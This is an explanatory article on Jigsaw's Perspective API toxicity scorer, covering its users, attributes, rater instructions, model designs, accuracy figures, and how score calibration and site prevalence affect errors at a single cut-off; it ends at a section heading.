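# Toxicity scoring at platform scale: Perspective API and the limits of a single cut-off score

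## What Perspective API was, who used it and what text it could score

Perspective API is a free web service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, that takes a piece of text and returns a number between 0 and 1 estimating how likely a reader is to find it toxic. Jigsaw defines toxic text as rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a conversation. An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another. In this case, a website sends Perspective a comment and uses the returned score to decide what to do with it. News sites, comment systems and a gaming platform have used the service since 2017 to help decide which comments to publish, and Jigsaw will shut it down on 31 December 2026.

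In July 2021 Fabio Votta, who wrote *peRspective* (2019), an R package for calling Perspective API, sent the service the question "What the hell is going on?" It returned a toxicity score of 0.61. "Please. I don't get it. Explain it again" scored 0.07, and a comment that called someone's writing "dumb and childish" and ended in an obscenity scored 0.96. Few moderators would hesitate over the last two, but the first is harder to judge. Most readers would probably take it for exasperation, even though its score is above the middle of the scale. A site still has to treat it as either toxic or not.

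### Scores, cut-offs and errors

Perspective scores several properties of a text separately. Jigsaw calls these properties attributes, and the main one is TOXICITY. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines it as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make someone leave a discussion. A score is the number for one attribute of one text.

To act on a score, a site must pick a cut-off, or threshold, at or above which it warns the author, holds the comment for a moderator or blocks it. A site would have flagged Votta's question with a cut-off of 0.5 but not with one of 0.7. The simplest rule a site can adopt is a single-feature threshold, which compares one score, usually TOXICITY, with one fixed number.

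To see how to count the mistakes such a rule makes, suppose a forum receives 100 comments. By the forum's own standards, 10 are abusive and 90 are acceptable, so the prevalence of abuse is 10 percent. The forum flags every comment that scores 0.8 or more, 12 in total.

| | Flagged (0.8 or more) | Let through (below 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 8 | 2 |
| Acceptable | 4 | 86 |

The 4 acceptable comments the rule flagged are false positives, and the 2 abusive comments it let through are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are abusive, here 8 out of 12, or 67 percent. Recall is the share of abusive comments the rule flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80 percent. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable comments the rule flags, here 4 out of 90, or about 4 percent.

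Precision and the false positive rate measure the same 4 wrongly flagged comments against different totals, so they can leave very different impressions. One in three flagged comments is harmless, yet an acceptable comment has less than a one in twenty chance of being flagged. If the forum raises its cut-off to 0.9, and only 5 abusive comments and 1 acceptable one still reach it, precision rises to 83 percent and recall drops to 50 percent.

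All of these figures depend on who decides which comments are abusive. A stricter forum would fill in the table differently, even with the same comments and scores.

### The six production attributes and the experimental ones

A site can ask for scores on several attributes in a single request. Lucy Vasserman, who leads engineering for Perspective, illustrated this in her slides *Conversation—AI* with the comment "Shut up. You're an idiot!" The table shows the scores she gave for the six attributes that had reached production status by 2021, meaning Jigsaw considered them tested well enough for live use.

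| Attribute | What it covers | Score for "Shut up. You're an idiot!" |
|---|---|---|
| TOXICITY | Rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness that may drive people away | 0.9 |
| SEVERE_TOXICITY | Very hateful or aggressive text; reacts much less to mild rudeness and friendly swearing | 0.1 |
| INSULT | Insulting or inflammatory remarks about a person or group | 0.4 |
| PROFANITY | Swearing and other obscene language | 0.4 |
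| IDENTITY_ATTACK | Hateful remarks about someone because of who they are | 0.2 |
| THREAT | A stated intention to hurt a person or group | 0.1 |

The numbers on the slide are round, and an insult score of 0.4 looks low for a sentence that calls someone an idiot. In Votta's run, a remark that a commenter was "just an idiot" scored 0.93 for toxicity, 0.96 for insult and 0.53 for severe toxicity. A site that blocked comments that scored 0.8 or more for TOXICITY would have stopped both remarks, but the same cut-off for SEVERE_TOXICITY would have let both through.

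Jigsaw also offered experimental attributes, which it had tested less than the production ones and advised sites not to rely on. Like the production attributes, SEXUALLY_EXPLICIT and FLIRTATION came from labels that paid online workers gave to comments. Eight more came from the moderation desk of The New York Times: ATTACK_ON_AUTHOR, ATTACK_ON_COMMENTER, INCOHERENT, INFLAMMATORY, LIKELY_TO_REJECT, OBSCENE, SPAM and UNSUBSTANTIAL. Several of these have little to do with abuse. UNSUBSTANTIAL picks out trivial or short comments, and LIKELY_TO_REJECT estimates the chance that the newspaper's moderators would reject a comment for any reason.

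People used them despite the warning. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021), a study of Perspective based on interviews, documentation and code, found that other news outlets used LIKELY_TO_REJECT to promote what one interviewee called "really high-quality discussion". Those outlets were applying one American newspaper's house rules to their own comments.

An attribute's status could also change over time and differ between languages. An earlier edition of the *peRspective* documentation listed INSULT, PROFANITY, THREAT and IDENTITY_ATTACK as experimental. By July 2021 those four had production status in English, German, Italian, Portuguese and Russian, but remained experimental in French and Spanish. Jigsaw therefore trusted an INSULT score less for a French comment than for a German one. In Arabic even TOXICITY was experimental.

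### From Wikipedia's talk pages to the closure notice

Jigsaw started in 2010 as a think tank called Google Ideas and took its present name in 2016. Perspective came out of its Conversation AI group. Rieder and Skop trace the project to a meeting between that group and women targeted by Gamergate, an organised online harassment campaign. The group concluded that abuse silences people. On that view, moderation protects expression, and the obstacle is the cost of human moderators, who cannot check every comment on a busy site.

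Two partners supplied many of the examples the program needed to recognise abuse. The group worked with the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, to study comments from talk pages, where editors argue about articles. The New York Times shared an archive of 16 million comments, going back to 2007, that its moderators had accepted or rejected. Google's Counter-Abuse Technology team worked on the models, which at first scored only English.

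Google and Jigsaw launched Perspective in February 2017, calling it "an early-stage technology" in Google's *When computers learn to swear*. The New York Times, The Guardian, The Economist and Wikipedia were testing it at that point, according to Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017), and other outlets could request access.

The service was free, but in June 2017 publishers had to apply and join a waiting list, CNN (2017) reported. Lucas Dixon, a research scientist at Jigsaw, declined to tell CNN how many were using the tool. The process later became faster, and applicants could expect a confirmation email within an hour, according to Google's developer guide, *Get started with Perspective API*. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), citing Rieder and Skop, notes that it remained unclear how Jigsaw chose among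 applicants. Google could keep the comments a site sent unless the site set the "doNotStore" option, and sites could send back corrected scores for Jigsaw to train on.

Jigsaw has since announced the end of the service. According to its notice, *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw stopped taking requests for new access or larger quotas after February 2026. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI capabilities have evolved, so "there is now less demand for a standalone tool" of this kind, and because its own mission has moved on to other problems. It offers sites no direct help with migration, but mentions that various tools inspired by Perspective exist.

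In 2021, Rieder and Skop asked what would happen if Google stopped the project, since small publishers could hardly build such a system themselves. Hartmann and colleagues now ask Jigsaw to release the models for each language and the instructions it gave to the people who labelled comments. Without these, they argue, nobody will be able to check a decade of scores. The more immediate problem for a site that leaves Perspective is that its cut-off may not carry over, because a 0.8 from another classifier need not mean the same thing.

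### Who used it, and for how many comments

In February 2021 Jigsaw announced that Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day, or nearly 6,000 a second. Users named in the announcement (Jigsaw, 2021) included The New York Times, the Spanish newspaper El País, the French newspaper Le Monde, the Portuguese media company Cofina and the European gaming platform FACEIT. They also included Coral and OpenWeb, commenting systems that many websites install instead of building their own. OpenWeb had 100 million active users a month.

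Commenting systems brought Perspective to sites that never dealt with Jigsaw. Coral, which belongs to Vox Media, served nearly 50 publishers in 12 countries, including The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post, according to company figures cited by Rieder and Skop. They also describe Disqus, another widely installed system, which showed moderators a tag based on the score, and El País, which warned commenters before they posted. Vasserman also named Reddit as a user in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023).

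Hartmann and colleagues treat the figure of 500 million as the peak, but Jigsaw has since given a higher one. Its *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, a later page, puts use at "almost two billion times a day" by over 1,000 partners. Traffic therefore grew after 2021, but because the page is undated, it is unclear when.

Sites differed in how much they relied on the score. From early on, Conversation AI advised against automated moderation because "the models make too many errors", and suggested using the scores to help people choose what to review. FACEIT nevertheless used the toxicity score to issue warnings and bans, and a human moderator stepped in when a player appealed. Jigsaw presented this as a success in its 2021 announcement, so following the advice was evidently not a condition of access.

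The New York Times is the most prominent case and the one with the most figures available. Before Perspective, its moderators read every comment before publication. CNN reported in 2017 that 14 moderators handled about 12,000 comments a day, so the paper could allow comments on only about 10 percent of articles. In June of that year it raised the share to about 25 percent and hoped to reach 80 percent by the end of the year.

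Accounts differ on how many more articles the New York Times opened to comments. *New York Times: Using AI to host better conversations* (Adams, 2018), written by a product manager at Jigsaw, reported that the newspaper had tripled the number of articles with comments and opened comments on all top stories on its homepage. If the newspaper published about as many articles as before, tripling from 10 percent gives roughly 30 percent, far below the 80 percent it had hoped for. Marcia Loughran, the newspaper's community editor, gave a smaller figure in the 2021 announcement, saying that the team had increased the number of articles open to comments "by about a third" since adopting the tool.

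The expansion is not in doubt, but a threefold rise is very different from a rise of one third. The two figures may have different starting points. Loughran may also have meant that comments were now open on about a third of articles, which would fit a tripling from 10 percent, but this is a guess.

The Times's success also depended on more than the TOXICITY score. The paper used a program called Moderator, developed with Jigsaw, that rated each comment on toxicity, obscenity and the likelihood that the paper would reject it. The models behind these ratings were trained partly on the paper's own archive, and human moderators still made decisions with the ratings in view. A small site that uses one general-purpose score and one cut-off has neither the archive nor the staff, so the Times's experience is weak evidence for how it would fare.

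Jigsaw's daily totals count requests, and each request is one text sent to the service. The number of comments that websites moderated with Perspective could be much smaller, and there is no way to work it out from the published totals.

Much of the traffic came from outside comment sections. Vasserman told Tech Brew that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic used Perspective to measure the toxicity of their language models' output and to remove toxic text from training data. Jigsaw's engineers noticed sudden spikes in requests around 2021, according to a Fast Company report excerpted by OODA Loop. AI developers had "millions or billions of pieces of text" and were asking whether Jigsaw could score them all in a day or a week. Researchers also submitted large collections of social media posts, often long after anyone could have moderated them.

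A genuine reader comment can generate more than one request. Coral used Perspective both to warn authors and to help moderators, so one comment could be scored twice. An author who rewrites a comment after a warning creates another request. A site may use the score only to move the comment up or down a list. At one request each, the 12,000 comments a day at The New York Times in 2017 would make up about one in 42,000 of the requests that Jigsaw reported for 2021.

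### What text it could score

Perspective's final list has 18 languages: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Swedish. In its February 2021 announcement, Jigsaw named only six languages, all western European.

A site could state the language of a comment or let the service detect it. Detection could be wrong for very short texts. When Votta sent the nonsense phrase "Hippi Hoppo", the service misidentified it as Japanese in Latin letters and did not score it, since it did not cover Japanese at the time. The service had no separate response for meaningless text, and a random string of consonants received a toxicity score of 0.14.

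Perspective API accepted only text. The November 2019 version of Google's technical description lists plain text and HTML, the markup language of web pages, as the only input formats. Perspective could not score a slur in a picture or an audio clip unless the site first converted it to text.

Each request carried one comment. The 2019 description includes an optional context field, where a site could put the article under discussion and the comment being answered. It also includes a field for naming the community, which Google says would let it "explore building community-specific models". In practice, however, Rieder and Skop found that Perspective classified each text individually, and Hartmann and colleagues describe it the same way five years later. The same sentence therefore got the same score whether its author was attacking a stranger, teasing a friend or quoting somebody else's abuse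 to object to it.

The earlier *peRspective* documentation gives a maximum length of 3,000 bytes per request, about 3,000 characters of plain English. Perspective may have scored much less than that. In a 2023 study of a cybercrime forum, Anna Talas and Alice Hutchings reported that it scored only the first 501 characters of a text. Hartmann and colleagues cite this finding and add that Jigsaw's published documentation omits the limit.

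In English, 501 characters is about 80 or 90 words, which is enough for most short replies but not for a long comment under a news article. If the limit applied generally, a commenter could open with a polite paragraph, put the abuse after it and be scored only on the polite paragraph. A site that knew about the limit could get around this by splitting long comments and sending each piece separately, though this would require more requests.

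## How a comment is turned into a score

Jigsaw collected people's ratings of comments, trained Perspective's models to predict those ratings, and used the models to score comments that nobody had rated. A score therefore depends on what Jigsaw asked the raters as well as on the model.

### The raters and their instructions

The ratings behind the TOXICITY attribute came from workers on Crowdflower, a website for small paid tasks. According to Rieder and Skop, workers read each comment without the conversation around it and rated it on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment, and they first had to pass a test on comments with known answers. The instructions included eight examples.

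Discourse, a maker of forum software, quotes Perspective's website as putting "very healthy contribution" at the non-toxic end of the scale. This differs from calling a comment harmless, since a dull comment can be harmless without being healthy. Jigsaw may have changed the scale, or the website may have described it loosely.

Workers also answered five yes-or-no questions, and Jigsaw used the answers to train PROFANITY, SEXUALLY_EXPLICIT, INSULT, THREAT and IDENTITY_ATTACK. Jigsaw trained SEVERE_TOXICITY on the same ratings as TOXICITY, but to detect only comments in the "very toxic" category.

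Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be rude or unreasonable and also likely to make someone leave a discussion. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that the workers who labeled comments could apply the label if either condition held, because their instructions covered comments that were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion".

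Under the raters' definition, a crude joke counts as toxic because it is rude, even if it would drive nobody away. A courteous but belittling reply also counts if it would make a newcomer leave the discussion. Everything that meets the public definition also meets the raters' definition, so the labels should cover more comments than a site would expect from the definition on Jigsaw's website. It is hard to say how many more, because workers labelling a long list of comments may have overlooked the word "or" in their definition.

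### From ten opinions to one number

Jigsaw combined the ratings of each comment into a single target, the number that the model is trained to predict. The target is usually the share of raters who called the comment toxic. If 6 out of 10 did so, the target is 0.6.

Jigsaw's largest public dataset consists of about 2 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017. Each comment carries the fraction of raters who considered it toxic, according to Sketch Engine's *Toxicity Corpus*. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI that detects toxic comments* reported that most comments had between 3 and 10 raters and a few had thousands. The target is less precise when there are fewer raters, because one person's opinion moves it by 0.1 with ten raters and by 0.33 with three.

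Some of Jigsaw's data is coarser. A set of Wikipedia comments in six languages, which TensorFlow distributes, records only whether most raters found a comment toxic. A comment that 6 out of 10 raters called toxic and one that all 10 called toxic both get a 1.

### Models trained on The New York Times's rejections

For the eight experimental attributes that came from The New York Times, Jigsaw trained a separate set of models on tags from the newspaper's moderators instead of labels from crowd workers. The moderators had for years tagged each comment they rejected with the reason.

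Nobody had designed the tags for this purpose. Bassey Etim, a former community editor at the newspaper, told Rieder and Skop that he would have wanted "a little more fine grained tags" if the team had known how they would be used. Moderators used one tag, "inflammatory", for most rejections. The INFLAMMATORY attribute is therefore based on a category that busy moderators applied to many kinds of comment.

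The moderators could also see which article a comment belonged to and what it was replying to, but the models received only the comment's text. If a moderator rejected a polite comment because it was unrelated to the article, the model was trained on that rejection without the information that explained it.

The TOXICITY score predicts how paid outside raters would judge a comment shown on its own, while LIKELY_TO_REJECT predicts how one newspaper's staff would judge it in the discussion where it was posted.

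### Counting words and letters

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) gave the earliest detailed account of the method in *Ex Machina*, a joint project of the Wikimedia Foundation and Jigsaw. They looked for personal attacks on Wikipedia's talk pages, a narrower target than toxicity, but collected ratings and trained models in much the same way.

In a random sample of 37,611 comments, a majority of raters saw an attack in only 0.9 percent. That gives a model few examples to learn from, so the team added 78,126 comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks. Nearly 17 percent of these were attacks.

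The model received each comment as a list of n-grams, which are runs of n neighbouring words or characters. "You idiot" is a run of two words, and "idio" is a run of four characters. The team tried runs of one or two words and runs of one to five characters. The list kept no other information about the order of the words or characters. The team fed the n-grams to either a small neural network or a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each n-gram and turns the total into a number between 0 and 1.

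Character runs worked better than words in every comparison. Wulczyn and colleagues suspect this is because people often misspell insults, deliberately or not. A model that counts words can't use "idi0t" if that spelling wasn't in its training data, but a model that counts character runs can still match the "idi" in it.

They also compared two kinds of training target, the majority vote and the share of raters who called a comment an attack. They measured the results by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless comment. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. For a neural network using character runs, training on shares instead of votes raised AUC from 0.959 to 0.966. This small gain is a little surprising because the test itself used majority votes, but training on how divided the raters were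 helped the model predict the majority vote.

To judge these figures, the team had 8,000 comments rated 20 times each. They treated ten of each comment's ratings as the truth and used the others to test how well people could predict it. The average of three people's ratings reached an AUC of 0.955, the average of five reached 0.971, and the model reached 0.972. On a second measure, which tested how well the scores followed the split among raters, the model did better than three people but worse than five. The team cautiously concluded that the model was as good as three raters.

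### Neural networks on word vectors

A model that counts n-grams has to learn about each insult separately. If "moron" is common in the training data and "imbecile" is rare, what the model learns about the first word does little to help it score the second. Word vectors reduce this problem by representing each word as a list of hundreds of numbers, computed from a very large body of text so that words used in similar ways have similar lists.

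When Rieder and Skop studied the production service, it turned each word into a vector with an open-source method called GloVe and passed the sequence of vectors to a neural network. Jigsaw's newest numbered version at the time, TOXICITY@6, dated from August 2018. Another version, TOXICITY_FAST, was somewhat less accurate but returned scores quickly enough for near-live chat.

For a while, these models performed well against larger ones. Pavlopoulos, Thain and colleagues reported in *ConvAI at SemEval-2019 Task 6* (2019) that in a competition on offensive social media posts that year, Perspective detected toxicity better than BERT, a large language model Google had released in 2018.

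BERT had more potential but took a lot of computing power to run. Jigsaw tried to get round this with distillation, in which a large "teacher" model scores many comments and a small "student" model learns to copy the scores. *Lost in Distillation* (Chvasta, Lees and colleagues, 2022) describes a BERT teacher that scored 28 million comments for a student that was a convolutional network. The student looks for telling patterns in runs of two to six neighbouring pieces of text and keeps only the strongest match for each pattern.

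The student matched its teacher on comments from Civil Comments, but that test missed a gap between them. On HateCheck, a set of short sentences written to expose particular weaknesses, the teacher had an AUC of 0.831 and the student only 0.664. The gap was widest on sentences that negate a hateful remark. This fits the student's design, which has no good way to connect a "not" with a word much further on.

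### The 2021 model, step by step

By 2021 Jigsaw had a separate model for each language. Nearly all large models of the time relied on a fixed vocabulary, a list of words and word fragments drawn up before training. Such models split new slang, emojis, disguised spellings and comments that switch between languages into fragments that carry little meaning.

Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, replaced the vocabulary with raw bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte, most Chinese characters three and most emojis four. Their design is a version of Charformer, a network from Google that learns how to group the bytes.

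1. It replaces each byte with a vector, which has 512 numbers in the smaller version of the model and 768 in the larger. A filter then blends each vector with those of its neighbours.
2. It divides the comment into blocks of one byte, then again into blocks of two, three and four bytes, and condenses each block into a single vector. If a comment begins with "idiot", the letter "d" falls into the blocks "d", "id", "idi" and "idio".
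3. It gives each block a score and converts the four scores at each position into weights that add up to 1. If *s*₁ to *s*₄ are the scores for the four block sizes, the weight of size *b* is *P*_b = exp(*s*_b) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + exp(*s*₃) + exp(*s*₄)). Scores of 0, 1, 1 and 2 would give weights of about 0.07, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.53.
4. It mixes the four block vectors in those proportions. With the weights above, the new vector for "d" would consist mostly of "idio". It then averages neighbouring positions, which halves the length of the sequence.
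5. It passes the sequence through a transformer encoder, a stack of 24 or 28 layers. In every layer, each position takes in information from all the others, so a "not" can affect how the model treats an insult several words later.
6. It takes the vector at the first position, where a marker stands in front of every comment, and computes one number *z* for each attribute. The sigmoid function, *p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)), turns *z* into a value between 0 and 1.

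The model learns the block scores in step 3 during training, along with everything else in the network, so its grouping can change when Jigsaw trains it on new text. A fixed vocabulary would always treat "idiot" the same way.

During training, the model's output *p* is compared with its target *y* using a penalty called sigmoid cross-entropy: *L* = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]. For a target of 0.6, an output of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.98, and an output of 0.6 gives the lowest possible penalty, 0.67. Training on shares therefore pushes the output towards the share of raters who would call the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw then scaled the outputs to a collection that was half toxic and half not before returning them. This affects how far a score can be read as a probability.

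### What the 2021 model learned from

Training had two stages. In the first, which required no ratings, the model learned to fill in missing stretches of text averaging about 20 bytes. Half of the text used in this stage came from ordinary web pages, and the other half from a private collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages. Websites had sent some of these to Perspective for scoring without turning off storage.

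The model cannot have used more than a small part of the 4.6 billion comments in that collection, even if each piece of text it trained on held several short ones. It trained for a million steps on 128 pieces at a time, or 128 million in all, and only half of those were comments.

In the second stage, Lees and colleagues trained the model on 38 million labelled records in 18 languages, with a large share in English. The records also came from comments that websites had sent to Perspective. Jigsaw had them translated into other languages, and human raters supplied the labels.

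### How accurate it was

The team built two versions, one with 102 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training) and one with 268 million. They tested both on 1.3 million comments in 12 languages, alongside the existing Perspective service, a multilingual BERT that Jigsaw had trained on comments, and mT5, a general multilingual model from Google. The table gives the AUC for five of the languages and the average for all 12.

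| Model | English | Russian | Chinese | Japanese | Indonesian | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing Perspective service | 0.974 | 0.907 | – | – | – | – |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.982 | 0.803 | 0.925 | 0.649 | 0.812 | 0.840 |
| mT5 (278 million parameters) | 0.973 | 0.888 | 0.997 | 0.887 | 0.791 | 0.906 |
| New model, smaller | 0.977 | 0.896 | 0.975 | 0.867 | 0.794 | 0.910 |
| New model, larger | 0.977 | 0.907 | 0.974 | 0.896 | 0.819 | 0.919 |

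For English, the new model scored 0.977, hardly better than the old service's 0.974, and BERT beat both. For Russian, the larger version only matched the old service. The new model's advantage was in languages that Perspective could not yet score, though its quality varied among them. In Indonesian, when given one toxic and one harmless comment, the larger version rated the harmless one as more toxic nearly one time in five.

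The change made more difference to unusual text. On comments that mixed languages, AUC rose from 0.716 for the old service to 0.902 for the larger new model, although the comparison disadvantaged the old service, which did not support some of the languages. The smaller version also did better than competing models on English comments in which the team had replaced letters with look-alikes, such as "@" for "a". It failed almost completely on veiled insults, and even the larger version, after extra training for the task, reached an AUC of only 0.607 on comments that were hostile without using hostile words.

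### Launch, speed and the older languages

Jigsaw deployed the larger model on 9 December 2021 for ten languages: Arabic, simplified Chinese, Czech, Dutch, Hindi, Hinglish, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean and Polish. It had tried other designs for these languages, but they were too inaccurate, too biased or too slow.

The new model typically took about 200 milliseconds to return a score. In a test, the smaller version needed only 45 milliseconds while handling 1,000 requests a second on a single chip. Part of the difference came from low demand, because the service processed requests in batches and had to wait for a batch to fill when few arrived. Jigsaw presented the model as a new generation, but at first its ten languages together brought in only about 15 requests a second, or 1.3 million a day. That was roughly a quarter of one percent of the 500 million a day that Jigsaw had announced for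 Perspective that February.

According to the paper's main text, English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish were still on earlier models, and Jigsaw planned to move them to the new one over time. The appendix, however, lists Russian among the languages already using the new model for TOXICITY, probably because Russian moved while the team was writing the paper. The appendix also says that sites could try the new model for English by requesting an attribute called TOXICITY_EXPERIMENTAL.

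On a later research page, Jigsaw says that the Charformer model "is used in PerspectiveAPI" but does not name any languages. Jigsaw also retrained its models without publishing a record of the changes, as Hartmann and colleagues complain, so a site could not look up which model had produced its scores.

The evidence about English is indirect. The new model trained on pieces of text of up to 512 bytes, or 512 characters in plain English. Talas and Hutchings found in 2023 that Perspective scored at most 501 characters of a comment, and the marker in front of each comment may account for the difference. If the limit comes from this model, English had moved to it by 2023, and Perspective scored only about the first 170 characters of a Chinese comment, since most Chinese characters take up three bytes.

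### Why a high AUC does not give the errors at a cut-off

Jigsaw reported the accuracy of its models mainly as AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. A site that blocks comments at 0.8 needs to know how many mistakes it will make at that cut-off, which AUC doesn't measure. If Perspective halved every score it returned, AUC would stay the same, because each toxic comment that used to score higher than a harmless one would still do so. But the site would no longer block anything, because no comment could score more than 0.5.

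AUC looks even more reassuring than it should when abuse is rare. Wulczyn and colleagues' model had an AUC of about 0.97 on a sample with extra comments from blocked users. For ordinary Wikipedia comments, they chose a cut-off of 0.425, where false positives and false negatives are equally common. At that cut-off, precision and recall were both 0.63, and the false positive rate was 0.34 percent.

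In 100,000 comments, of which 0.9 percent are attacks, those rates work out roughly as follows.

| | Flagged (above 0.425) | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks (900) | 567 | 333 |
| Harmless (99,100) | 333 | 98,767 |

The model missed more than a third of the attacks, and more than a third of the comments it flagged were harmless. Both figures are consistent with an AUC of 0.97, which means that an attack on average scores higher than 97 percent of harmless comments. The other 3 percent of the 99,100 harmless comments is nearly 3,000, more than three times the number of attacks.

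If the published figures for English held for these 100,000 comments, an attack would on average score below about 2,580 harmless comments with the old service and about 2,280 with the new model. How many of those a site would flag depends on where it sets its cut-off.

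## What a score of 0.9 does and does not mean

Jigsaw told Perspective's users to read a toxicity score as the share of people who would find the comment toxic. In documentation that a user quoted in a GitHub question, Jigsaw explained that a TOXICITY score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" would mean that "8 out of 10 people would perceive that comment as toxic". On this reading, a score of 0.9 means that 9 in 10 people would find the comment toxic.

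Researchers often repeat the explanation that a Perspective score is the share of people who would judge a text toxic. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) takes 0.8 to mean around 80 percent of users, and *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) takes 0.7 to mean 7 out of 10 people. According to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), Perspective gives a text 0.6 if 6 out of 10 raters labelled it toxic, but the share of raters is the training target, and the score is only a prediction of it.

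One way to check such predictions is to see whether they are calibrated. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Why model calibration matters and how to achieve it* (2021) gives the example of a weather forecaster, whose forecasts are well calibrated if it rains on about 40 percent of the days for which she forecast a 40 percent chance. Similarly, a toxicity score is calibrated if about 80 percent of the texts scored 0.8 are toxic. Modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated unless somebody adjusts their output.

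Calibration concerns groups of comments, while Jigsaw's explanation concerns the readers of a single comment, so a score can fit one and not the other. Suppose each comment's score equals the share of readers who would call it toxic. If five readers judged each comment independently and the majority decided, they would label as toxic about 84 percent of the comments scored 0.7 and about 99 percent of those scored 0.9. If Jigsaw's explanation is right, the share of high-scoring comments that a majority calls toxic should therefore be higher than the scores themselves.

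### The half-toxic reference set

Hartmann and colleagues reject Jigsaw's reading, arguing that the score does not correspond to any real quantity, such as prevalence, severity or agreement among raters, because Jigsaw normalised it on a dataset that was half toxic. Real comment sections contain a much smaller share of toxic comments.

Two papers from 2020 describe the method as isotonic regression. This fits a staircase-shaped curve that converts the model's raw output into the share of toxic comments found at that output in a labelled dataset. If 75 percent of the comments with raw outputs near 0.6 were toxic, the service would return 0.75 for them. The curve never falls, so it never reverses the order of two comments. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, noted that Jigsaw had not published the full details. They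 understood the main purpose to be keeping 0.8 useful as a cut-off whenever Jigsaw updated the model.

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, a study of toxic output from language models, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) drew the opposite conclusion to Hartmann and colleagues. They wrote that because Jigsaw had calibrated the model with isotonic regression, "we can meaningfully interpret the score as a probability of toxicity". The two positions are less opposed than they seem, because a score can be well calibrated on a half-toxic dataset and still be far too high for a forum where 2 percent of comments are toxic.

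The evidence for the even split is old. Hartmann and colleagues take it from Jigsaw's 2017 release notes, and Gehman's and Vidgen's teams still cited Jigsaw's page on normalisation in 2020, before the new model of December 2021. Hartmann and colleagues also cite work by Nogara and Pierri, but in the 2023 version, *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues wrote only that the score "does not have a meaning in absolute terms". Jigsaw had a good reason to keep the old scale for later models, since many sites had built a cut-off into their software, but none of these papers establishes that it did.

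Nogara and colleagues found that the scale was not consistent across languages. In late 2023 they scored German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, then scored English machine translations of them. The median score was 0.132 for the German tweets and 0.012 for the translations. The gap is unlikely to come from translation softening the text, because Italian tweets scored almost the same before and after translation into English.

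They also found that a few values, each repeated to eight decimal places, made up more than 10 percent of the scores for tweets from German-speaking countries. They could not find the cause. A staircase-shaped curve could produce this pattern, because every raw output on the same step gets the same score. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why the pattern didn't appear in other languages.

### Correcting a score for prevalence

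If Jigsaw did calibrate the scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, a site can adjust them for the share of its own comments that are toxic. For example, if 90 of 1,000 toxic comments and 10 of 1,000 harmless ones from that dataset score about 0.9, then 90 percent of the comments with that score are toxic, matching the score.

A forum where 5 percent of comments are toxic has 19,000 harmless comments for every 1,000 toxic ones. If comments of each kind score as before, 90 toxic and 190 harmless comments will score about 0.9, so only 32 percent of the comments with that score are toxic.

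The general formula uses odds, which are a probability divided by its complement. A comment with score *s* has odds of *s* / (1 − *s*) on the half-toxic dataset. Since toxic and harmless comments are equally common there, these odds are also the ratio of how often the score occurs among toxic comments to how often it occurs among harmless ones. By Bayes' theorem, a site with prevalence *p* multiplies this ratio by its own starting odds:

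new odds = *s* / (1 − *s*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

The probability is the new odds divided by one plus the new odds. A score of 0.9 corresponds to old odds of 9. At 5 percent prevalence, the new odds are 9 × 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.47, and the probability is 0.47 / 1.47, or 32 percent. At 1 percent prevalence, the new odds are 0.09 and the probability is about 8 percent.

| Score | 10% prevalence | 5% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
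|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 21% | 11% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 31% | 17% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 32% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 84% | 50% |

The row for 0.9 covers comments that score close to 0.9. A site that flags everything from 0.9 upwards also catches comments that score 0.95 or 0.99, so the share of its flagged comments that are toxic will be larger than the figure in that row.

The correction assumes that the scores are calibrated on a half-toxic dataset, and that toxic and harmless comments on the site each have the same spread of scores as those in the dataset. A gaming forum where friends swear at each other would break the second assumption, because many of its harmless comments would score high. The true share of toxic comments at 0.9 would then be lower than the figure in the table.

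A site also needs to estimate its own prevalence of toxic comments by having people read a random sample. At 1 percent prevalence, a sample of 500 comments would contain about five toxic ones, too few for a precise estimate.

### Relabelling tweets from the 2017 British election

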